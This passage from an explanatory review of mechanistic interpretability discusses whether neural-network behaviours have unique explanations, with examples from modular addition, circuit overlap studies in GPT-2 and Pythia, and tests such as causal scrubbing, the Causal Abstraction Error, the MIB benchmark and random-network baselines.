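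Google DeepMind's team would welcome a very complicated method if it clearly beat simple ones on a task that matters. A sparse autoencoder that only reconstructed activations more accurately would not convince them, because nobody knows how much accuracy would be enough or what it would let us do.

Gao would count progress on stricter measures of understanding, whether or not it was immediately useful. In one such test, researchers write explanations of when each feature is active, use them to predict its activations, and replace the real values in the network with these predictions. If the explanations are good, the network should work as well as before. Another test is *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers replace activations with values from other inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation. Gao says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions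 of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He proposes building a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, as a step towards larger ones.

Both sides accept evidence from predictions that could have turned out wrong. In an example from Nanda's team, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Gao and colleagues provided the same kind of evidence when they used their bracket-closing circuit to predict a failure on long lists. The pragmatists would still ask why that result matters for the models people use. They hold research on tiny models to a higher standard because its results may reflect quirks that larger models don't share.

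## Does a behaviour have only one explanation?

Under any of the five views, two rival explanations can meet the standard equally well. Researchers often write as if this couldn't happen, for example when they say they have found "the circuit" for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They borrowed a term from statistics, where a model is *identifiable* if only one setting of its parameters fits the data. In their usage, an explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation also satisfies the stated criteria.

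### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. Descriptions of a cash register at different levels are compatible, and so are explanations of different behaviours or different networks. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour, simplify the network in the same way, and attribute different computations to it. The computations can differ because the algorithms differ, or because the same algorithm is located in different parts of the network.

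For example, the max network outputs the larger of the values of two units, h1 and h2. One researcher claims that the input reaches the output through h1, and another claims it does so through h2. Each unit reproduces the behaviour perfectly by itself, so correct answers alone aren't enough to choose between the two claims.

Having more than one explanation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify the parts responsible for a behaviour, because if they remove one circuit to stop a harmful behaviour, another might keep it going. It also matters to anyone looking for the algorithm a network carries out. If two rival algorithms had perfect interchange scores, the scores couldn't show which one the network uses. The triviality theorem already showed this for unrestricted alignment maps. Proofs are much less affected, because two valid proofs about the same network can't contradict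 each other, though one may be shorter or give a tighter bound.

People who compare explanations by their virtues expect to find rivals, so they have a problem only if the best explanations tie. A tie would also cast doubt on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further belief that a network contains one explanation for researchers to extract. For a pragmatist, rival explanations are a problem only when they would lead people to act differently.

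### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network on *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They tested each one by deleting all other units and connections and running the circuit on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

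They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. One circuit can be read in several ways. For example, suppose a network computes h1 = A + B and h2 = max(0, A + B − 1), and outputs h1 − 2h2.

| A | B | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To read h1 as a gate, we choose a cut-off and call values above it 1 and the rest 0. A cut-off of 0.5 makes h1 "A or B", and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it "A and B". "A and B" fails because h1 and h2 would then both be 0 in the top two rows, which have different outputs. With h1 as "or" and h2 as "and", the output could be "h1 and not h2" or "exactly one of h1 and h2". These gates differ only when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, which no input produces, so this network has two valid interpretations.

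Such choices multiply from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. They took two candidates. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether not both are, and the other checks for "only A" and "only B". For each candidate, they tried every way of matching its intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They kept a match if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100% and no larger match contained it. This gave 159 perfect mappings, with some for each algorithm. The body of the paper therefore counts 45,543 + 159 explanations and says that most are incompatible. (One figure also mentions 25 "unique abstractions", which the text doesn't explain.)

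I would not take the larger number at face value, because many of these explanations can be separated by further tests.

If we set h1 to 0 and h2 to 1 in the small network above, the output is −2, which counts as 0, so "h1 and not h2" is the right gate. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from another network, and the top two differ in just this way. Their search compared activations on ordinary inputs, without interventions.

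Other rivals are the same algorithm in different words. For that other network, the researchers tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and four matched perfectly. All four are versions of "at least one, but not both". Two are equivalent by a standard rule of logic, and the other two add a redundant check. But relabelling can't reconcile the two candidates in the main example, because their intermediate steps, "at least one input is 1" and "only A is 1", group the inputs differently. Yet both candidates passed a test that used interventions.

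The number of explanations depends on the network's size and training:

| Change | Interpretations of circuits | Mappings of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| From two to five units per hidden layer | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training on up to four gates at once | Falls | Falls |
| Adding noise to the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | Average stays at 9.9 |
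| Training to a very low error | Little change | Slightly fewer algorithms match |

In the experiment on size, no network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. These figures exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time.

They also tried a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. So size alone doesn't remove the problem, although a circuit still only had to give the right answers to count as perfect.

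### Addition on a clock

Arithmetic tasks allow a closer look at rival explanations, because researchers have worked out in detail how small networks might do them. In *modular addition*, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113. The network first memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, and much later began to get the other pairs right.

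They concluded that the network adds by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, the number n would sit at an angle of 30n degrees, and the network would add 8 and 6 as follows:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of each angle. For 8, at 240°, these are −0.50 and −0.87. For 6, at 180°, they are −1 and 0.
2. It combines them with the rules for adding angles. The cosine of the sum is (−0.50)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.50, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.50)(0) = 0.87. These belong to the angle 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
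3. It scores each possible answer c by 0.50 cos(30c°) + 0.87 sin(30c°), which equals cos(60° − 30c°). The score is 1 for c = 2 and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3.

The right answer, c = 2, scores highest, but only by a small margin. The network can widen the gap by adding scores from a second circle, on which each step is 150° instead of 30°. On that circle, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The total is then 2 for c = 2 and 0 for 1 and 3. The next highest total is 1, for 0 and 4.

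With 113 numbers, a single circle could give the right answer a score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours' scores. The trained network used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees. If we weight the five circles equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours each score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing the real scores with that sum reduced the loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

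*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then showed that very similar networks often add in another way. It called the rotation method the *clock* and the other method the *pizza*. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction 210°. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a straight cut through a pizza, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

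For a circle with step w, the two methods give an answer c these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both give the right answer the highest score, but the pizza's scores shrink as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 7 and 1 on a 12-hour clock is the centre, which lies on every line, so that circle gives no information. The network then has to use circles with other steps. A clock network would give the right answer the same score for every pair.

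Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of attention. Some ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. These results show that we can't infer a network's method from its task, even for something as simple as addition. They don't show that one network has two explanations, because the clock and the pizza describe different networks.

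### Two accounts of the same task

A sharper conflict arose over *groups*. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling three cards. Modular addition is also a group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation account to groups in general by giving each element a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network would multiply the matrices for a and b, then compare the result with the matrix for each possible answer c. It does this with the *trace*, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal:

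score of c = trace(M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹)

When the matrices are rotations, the trace is twice the cosine in the clock's formula. For shuffles of three cards, we can use matrices of zeros and ones, and the score is then the number of cards on which c agrees with the true answer. The right shuffle scores 3 and every other shuffle scores 1 or 0.

In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles and argued instead that the neurons track *cosets*, such as the set of all shuffles that move the first card to second place. If b moves the first card to second place, and a then moves the second card to third place, the combined shuffle moves the first card to third place. Enough facts like this determine the combined shuffle without matrix multiplication.

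The same weights can support both accounts. The matrix for a shuffle has a 1 in the second row of its first column exactly when the shuffle moves the first card to second place, so a pattern that encodes cosets also looks like part of a matrix. The accounts differ in how the network uses this information, which we can't learn just by finding it in the weights.

Later that year, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed an account that covers both. It uses a finite set of directions that the group's matrices only rearrange. The group elements that take one direction to another form a coset, so the account includes both matrices and cosets. They turned the account into a compact proof, which guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five items. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

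This is the clearest case so far of a stricter test helping to settle a dispute, because the proofs revealed gaps that the earlier evidence had not. But a weak guarantee can also result from a weak proof, and the result does not show how the other 55% of the networks work.

### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that we can identify any whole number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. To add 7 and 11 with numbers that wrap around at 15, we can therefore add the remainders separately. Dividing by 3 leaves 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and wrap around to 0. Dividing by 5 leaves 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The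 only number below 15 with remainders 0 and 3 is 3, which matches the ordinary sum, 18, after it wraps around at 15.

Because 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller remainders like this. But each circle in the network still narrows the answer down to the numbers near one point on that circle, and several circles together leave only one number.

If this is right, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one step of a shared algorithm. They still predict different levels of confidence from the network when two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle. So whether we count one explanation or two depends on the level we ask about, much as it did for the cash register.

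A rival explanation can also appear because researchers chose unsuitable coordinates. In earlier studies of modular multiplication, networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to how those studies ordered the numbers. When numbers wrap around at 7, for example, each number from 1 to 6 can be written as a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which wraps around to 5, just as 2 × 6 = 12 does. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding these exponents on a clock.

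### Circuits that hardly overlap

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can search for several and compare them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits behind the same ability in GPT-2 small. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set every edge outside a circuit to zero, so the circuit had to work alone.

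Researchers found two circuits for indirect object identification, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

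Another of their results suggests that the two circuits are not independent mechanisms. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the few edges the two circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the model isn't there to interfere with it.

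They then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20, which they take as evidence against a common core. But if each search had picked its edges at random, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20, and those 11 edges alone were enough to get over 90% of the answers right.

Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three edges from the 11, with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first feed-forward layer, then to the values of one late attention head, and from there to the output. Because the head's queries and keys receive no input, it has to attend equally to every word. This head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, so it probably lowers the repeated name's score more than the right name's, leaving the right name ahead. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to the right name and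 lowers its score. If this reading is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by a different mechanism from the intact model's.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model had almost no effect, but removing two reduced accuracy to about 31%. The researchers also found good circuits without any of the three, though only after separating the sentences by the order of the names. Separating them makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name every time.

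Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose each edge adds its own contribution to the scores, and two sets of edges with little overlap have nearly the same total effect. If the model prefers its answers by a clear enough margin, both sets will give those answers. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist. Chen and colleagues support this assumption by arguing that a network has so many subsets of edges that some must have nearly equal effects. But the two sets must have nearly equal effects on every test sentence, so the argument is weaker for large and varied tests.

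### Circuits that differ but work alike

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model does. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed condition. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in all.

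In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their edges on average, and two circuits from the same band shared only 38%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Edges that seemed specialised for rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

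The internal states were interchangeable too. The researchers replaced the state at the last word with the state from a run on another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other run at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two runs came from the same band.

To check that the test could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these models, removing attention heads disrupted copying but not use of the table, and removing feed-forward layers did the reverse. The circuits for the two cues shared only 21% of their edges, while circuits from repeated searches under one cue shared 79%. The edges specific to one cue gave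 no benefit under the other.

This control makes the main result much more convincing. However, the circuits show only which components are connected, and the same connection could carry different information at different words. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, but neither task required much understanding of the text.

The findings of the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits with little overlap, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues examined how the circuits found by an ordinary search differ. They found direct evidence that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can be equally valid, but they leave open whether the model itself has more than one way of reaching the answer. Neither paper shows that a language model normally uses two independent mechanisms for one of these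 tasks.

### Would stricter criteria leave only one?

Some competing explanations pass only because the criteria are weak. In the max network, for example, Wang and colleagues' completeness test rules out both h1 alone and h2 alone. Méloux and colleagues used accuracy as the only criterion when they counted their 85 circuits, so this test might have ruled out many of them.

Circuits also become more alike, though still far from identical, when they have to match more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues ran one search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

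Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest that an explanation should cover all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

If an explanation had to predict the result of every possible intervention exactly, only a full description of the network would qualify. That description would be unique but far too long to understand. Any shorter explanation leaves out some interventions, and two explanations that leave out different ones may both be acceptable. Researchers therefore have to say which interventions matter before they can ask whether an explanation is unique.

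### Living with several explanations

Philosophers who defend *explanatory pluralism* hold that the world is too complex for one complete explanation, and that several can be correct because they serve different purposes. This view fits the cash register, but it doesn't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues constructed, because they kept the purpose fixed. Classical mechanics is a closer comparison. Physicists can formulate it in terms of forces or energy, and the two formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

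A pragmatist could treat rival circuits in the same way, as long as they lead to the same predictions and successful interventions. But the rivals may give the same answers only on the cases someone has tested. A circuit that detects the repeated name and one that always selects the first name will give different answers when the order of the names changes.

To decide between rival explanations, researchers can look for an intervention or a new input for which the predictions differ, and try it on the full network. If none exists even in principle, the explanations probably describe the same mechanism in two ways, like the formulas related by a rule of logic. If only one prediction is correct, the other explanation was wrong, and the earlier criteria were too weak to show it.

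It is also possible that both rival explanations describe real routes through the network. In that case, blocking either route alone should leave the behaviour intact, and blocking both should destroy it, as in the max network. The correct explanation would include both routes. A good next experiment on the two circuits with 96 shared edges would be to keep the shared edges and remove the rest of each circuit from the full model, first separately and then together.

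## Can the tests tell correct explanations from incorrect ones?

A test is only useful if false explanations usually fail it. We can't check this on an ordinary language model, because nobody knows which explanations of it are true. So researchers have to try their tests on systems they already understand.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to whole instructions, so they knew what a good explanation would look like.

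Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether it could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only some of the games needed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring influence from the order of events found some real connections but missed others.

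The measurements were accurate but didn't show how the chip works. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. This is one reason to study networks on narrow tasks. Although a chip is very different from a brain or a trained network, they saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

### Misleading explanations of neural networks

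In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the meaning of neurons in BERT by reading the sentences that activated each one most strongly. Within one dataset, a neuron often seemed to respond to a single simple concept, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to respond to a different one. This was partly because each dataset covered only a narrow range of English sentences.

Simplified copies of a network can mislead in a similar way. Friedman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified their internal states by keeping only the main directions or by grouping similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs but less well on new kinds of input. Each version sometimes handled new inputs that the other failed on, so a researcher who studied only the simplified version could underestimate or overestimate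 how well the network handles them.

More varied inputs would expose both of these mistakes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a third in 2024 that can remain even if an intervention works on every input. Suppose a network takes a number x and has three hidden units:

h1 = x  h2 = 0  h3 = x  output = 2h2 + h3

The input reaches the output only through h3, because h1 isn't connected to the output and h2 is connected but always 0. Suppose a researcher looks only at h1 and h2 and describes them by their average, s = (h1 + h2)/2, and half their difference, d = (h1 − h2)/2. This rotates the plane by 45° and rescales it. She runs the network on x = 1 and swaps in values from a run on x = 3.

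| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 1, with h1 from the second run | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, with h2 from the second run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, with s from the second run | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For any two inputs, swapping s while keeping d fixed gives exactly the output of the second run, so s seems to carry x to the output. But the swap works by making h2 equal to 1, a value no input produces, and this activates a normally dormant pathway. Setting s to 0 also changes the output, yet setting both h1 and h2 to 0 does not.

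Makelov and colleagues found this effect in language models, on indirect object identification and factual recall. It resembles the parasite features described earlier, except that here the network does use the variable, and the explanation is wrong only about the variable's location.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the formal definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out explanations that both sides considered good. They also attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The later work on parasite features suggests that the problem isn't limited to one training procedure, but it doesn't answer the objection to the definition. Makelov and colleagues accepted that such interventions can work, and showed a successful case in which they knew where to look from earlier work on the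 circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

In the toy network, the claim about s is wrong because it leaves out h3. A test can detect such an error by also changing the parts that an explanation leaves out. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of this kind in 2022. Any explanation implies that certain activations could be replaced without affecting the behaviour. The researchers make as many of these replacements as they can at once and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

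For example, suppose a network receives three numbers. Someone claims that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and a later part D checks whether at least one of them is. According to this explanation, the third number and everything else in the network are irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
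2. Replace each part's activation with its value on a random input that should give the same result for that part. For instance, A could take its value from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3.
3. Give every part that the explanation leaves out its value on a random input.
4. Apply the same rules to whatever feeds into A, B and D. Since A should depend only on the first number, the other two numbers that reach A can be random.
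5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the results with the original network's.

The replacement values all come from real runs, so each part still receives the kind of values it usually does. On the toy network, the claim that s carries x fails this test, because that claim allows us to replace h3 with its value on a random input, which makes the output random. The claim that h3 carries x passes, because h2 is 0 on every input.

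Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to their explanation, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They scored the explanation on a scale where 0% is the network's loss when the labels are shuffled and 100% is its normal loss.

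| What the explanation covers | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| Also how the first two heads make their check | 88% |
| Also how the third head makes its check, but not the first two | 84% |
| How all three heads make their checks | 72% |

A more detailed explanation allows more replacements, so its errors have more chances to show up. The 72% result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the loss was 1.22, while a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true proportion, would have a loss of 0.57. The loss was high partly because the network was still very confident when it was wrong. It classified 82% of the sequences correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

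The method also showed that a popular explanation was incomplete. In a model with two attention layers, a simple account of how induction heads continue repeated text recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding more routes to the account, for instance by letting the head match three tokens instead of one.

A false explanation can still score well. If two properties nearly always occur together, it is hard to tell from the test which one the network uses. When Redwood's explanation mentioned equal numbers of brackets but not the opening bracket, it still recovered 88%, and nobody could have worked out from that figure alone what was missing. As with faithfulness, leaving out parts that lower performance, such as negative name movers, can also make the score too high and hide other gaps in the explanation. Some explanations can't be tested at all, because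 the dataset has no other input with the required property.

Redwood proposed letting an opponent add claims to an explanation, choosing the ones that change its score most. This could reveal what the explanation had missed. One of the method's developers later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. The developer thought few others had adopted the method because it takes effort to use and makes explanations look bad.

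### Ten systems with known explanations

Nobody knew the bracket network's true mechanism in full, so its scores can't show how reliable causal scrubbing is. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten systems for which scientists agree on a high-level explanation, and made broken versions to test which measures could distinguish them from the originals. The table shows seven of the systems.

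| System | Detailed simulation | Accepted explanation | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law | Wrong exponent for temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Heat doesn't spread |
| Genes in a fly embryo | Gene activity in six cells | A signal in one cell activates a gene in its neighbours | Wrong cells |
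| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates that add two bits | "Or" in place of "exclusive-or" |
| MOS 6502 chip | Transistors | Processor instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |
| Small transformer | Activations | Program that ranks three tokens | Ranking reversed |

The other three were heat in two dimensions, a magnet, and a logic circuit that adds 2-bit numbers.

Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures. Some only compare outputs on ordinary runs, some compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, some test whether the explanation's variables can be read from the system's internal states, and some use interventions. A good measure had to give a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures based on causal abstraction distinguished valid explanations from broken ones most reliably. Many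 of the others worked on only some of the systems or gave valid explanations a high error.

The researchers then built six small cases in which a false explanation is especially hard to detect. In one, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The false explanation is m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so they agree on every ordinary run. They also agree after an interchange intervention. If we run x = 1 and swap in m from a run on x = 4, the system uses m = 8 and the explanation uses m = 12, but both give z = 11. But if we set m to 6 in both, the system gives z = 9 and the explanation gives z = 7.

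Another case has a hidden backup. In the explanation, the input x sets m, and m sets the output y. But y is also 1 whenever exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is 1. Both are 0 on ordinary runs, so a researcher can discover the backup only by changing a or b, which are irrelevant according to the explanation.

Interchange intervention accuracy detected the false explanation in only two of the six cases. One of its failures is puzzling. In the system, x sets m and m sets y, but in the false explanation, x sets y directly. Swapping m should therefore change the system's output but not the explanation's, and the test should have detected that difference.

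### The Causal Abstraction Error

The only measure to detect all six errors was a new one, the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE). It starts from the condition for causal abstraction introduced earlier, in which L is the system, H is the high-level model, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The CAE is the average mismatch over many randomly chosen interventions i:

CAE = average of D(Run(H_ω(i)), τ(Run(Lᵢ)))

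D measures the difference between the two results, for example as a squared error. If the two results always match, the CAE is 0. Each intervention can set several variables at once, and some add random noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right to leave them out, the noise should not change the result. Without this noise, the CAE missed two of the six errors, including the hidden backup.

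About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more. If a false explanation goes wrong on a fraction p of interventions, we need about 3/p interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. An error that appears once in a million interventions would take about 3 million. Méloux and colleagues tested transformers that rank up to 15 tokens and confirmed that the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

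The CAE can also show where an explanation stops working. The error of the ideal gas law rose steadily as the researchers increased the density of the gas. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stayed accurate up to higher densities, but it also failed once the density was high enough.

The evidence for adding noise to the left-out parts is weaker than the headline result suggests. In most of the ten systems, the explanation leaves out nothing that noise could be added to. Méloux and colleagues list two exceptions, the gene network and the logic circuit, but elsewhere they describe the logic circuit as having no such parts either. Most of the support therefore comes from two of the six small cases, which they designed to contain this kind of error.

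The noise can also count against an explanation that is true of every ordinary run. In the toy network with the dormant pathway, the three tests would give these results:

| Claim | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| s carries x to the output | pass | fail | fail |
| h3 carries x to the output | pass | pass | fail |

The second claim fails because noise in h2 changes the output, although h2 is always 0 in normal use. Leaving h2 out is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the network usually works, but not for someone worried that an attacker could activate it. The choice between causal scrubbing and the CAE therefore depends partly on which conditions the explanation should cover.

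The CAE also takes the translation τ as given, so the false explanation with m = 3x would be correct if τ multiplied the system's m by 1.5. Méloux and colleagues wrote every translation in the benchmark by hand, but researchers studying a language model usually have to search for one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the CAE can't by itself rule out a translation contrived to pass, which is the same problem that unrestricted alignment maps had.

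The systems in the benchmark also have little in common with a language model. The only neural network among them is a tiny transformer that Tracr compiled from code, so it learned nothing from data, and we know where it represents each variable, which we don't for a trained model. Random noise might push a large model into states so unusual that almost any explanation would fail. The results give good reason to distrust measures that failed on these simple systems, but they don't show that the CAE would work on a language model.

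### A benchmark on language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on five language models and four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic. One part tests how well methods find the circuit for a task, and the other tests how well they find where a model stores a given variable.

MIB scores circuits of different sizes on how well they perform and how closely they match the model. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated the effect of each connection from gradients or learned which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons.

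These rankings help a researcher choose a method, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting explanations are true. For most of its models, MIB has to rely on measures like faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy, and false explanations can also score well on these. Distributed alignment search also has an advantage in the rankings because it learns its directions by making the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores.

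MIB includes one model with a known circuit. It comes from Gupta et al. (2024), who trained small transformers to carry out computations in parts chosen beforehand. These models are a useful step between compiled networks and ordinary ones because they learn their weights by training but still have a known circuit. However, their training forces them to use a tidy circuit, which ordinary training might not produce.

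### Tests against random networks

Another way to check a method is to apply it to something that has nothing to explain. In a 2009 demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 spots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, we should expect about ten.

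*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat their explanations as statistical and causal claims. They should therefore compare a result with what the same method finds when the explanation is false. A network with random weights is a simple choice for this comparison.

Several methods have failed this kind of test. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave almost the same results afterwards. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and an automatic procedure rated many of the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. The perfect interchange scores on random Pythia models, described earlier, are another example.

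To turn this into a statistical test, a researcher can apply the whole procedure, including any training of an alignment map, to N random networks and count the number k that score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). If none of 99 random networks scores as well, the p-value is 0.01. Repeating the whole procedure matters because a flexible map can learn the task by itself and so raise the random networks' scores too.

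Passing this test shows that the result depends on something the network learned, but not that the explanation is right. For example, a parasite feature in a trained model might pass because it relies on a direction that training created. Similarly, the transistors that followed the brightness of the screen would probably look special compared with those in a randomly wired chip, which couldn't run a game.

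Other comparisons are more demanding. Shi and colleagues compared published circuits with random ones from the same model, so a circuit couldn't succeed just because the model had been trained. Researchers could also compare an explanation with a specific rival, such as another algorithm for the same task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that correcting the statistics was enough for the salmon but won't always be enough for a neural network, because rival explanations can fit the same recorded activations.

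## Mechanisms that appear in many explanations

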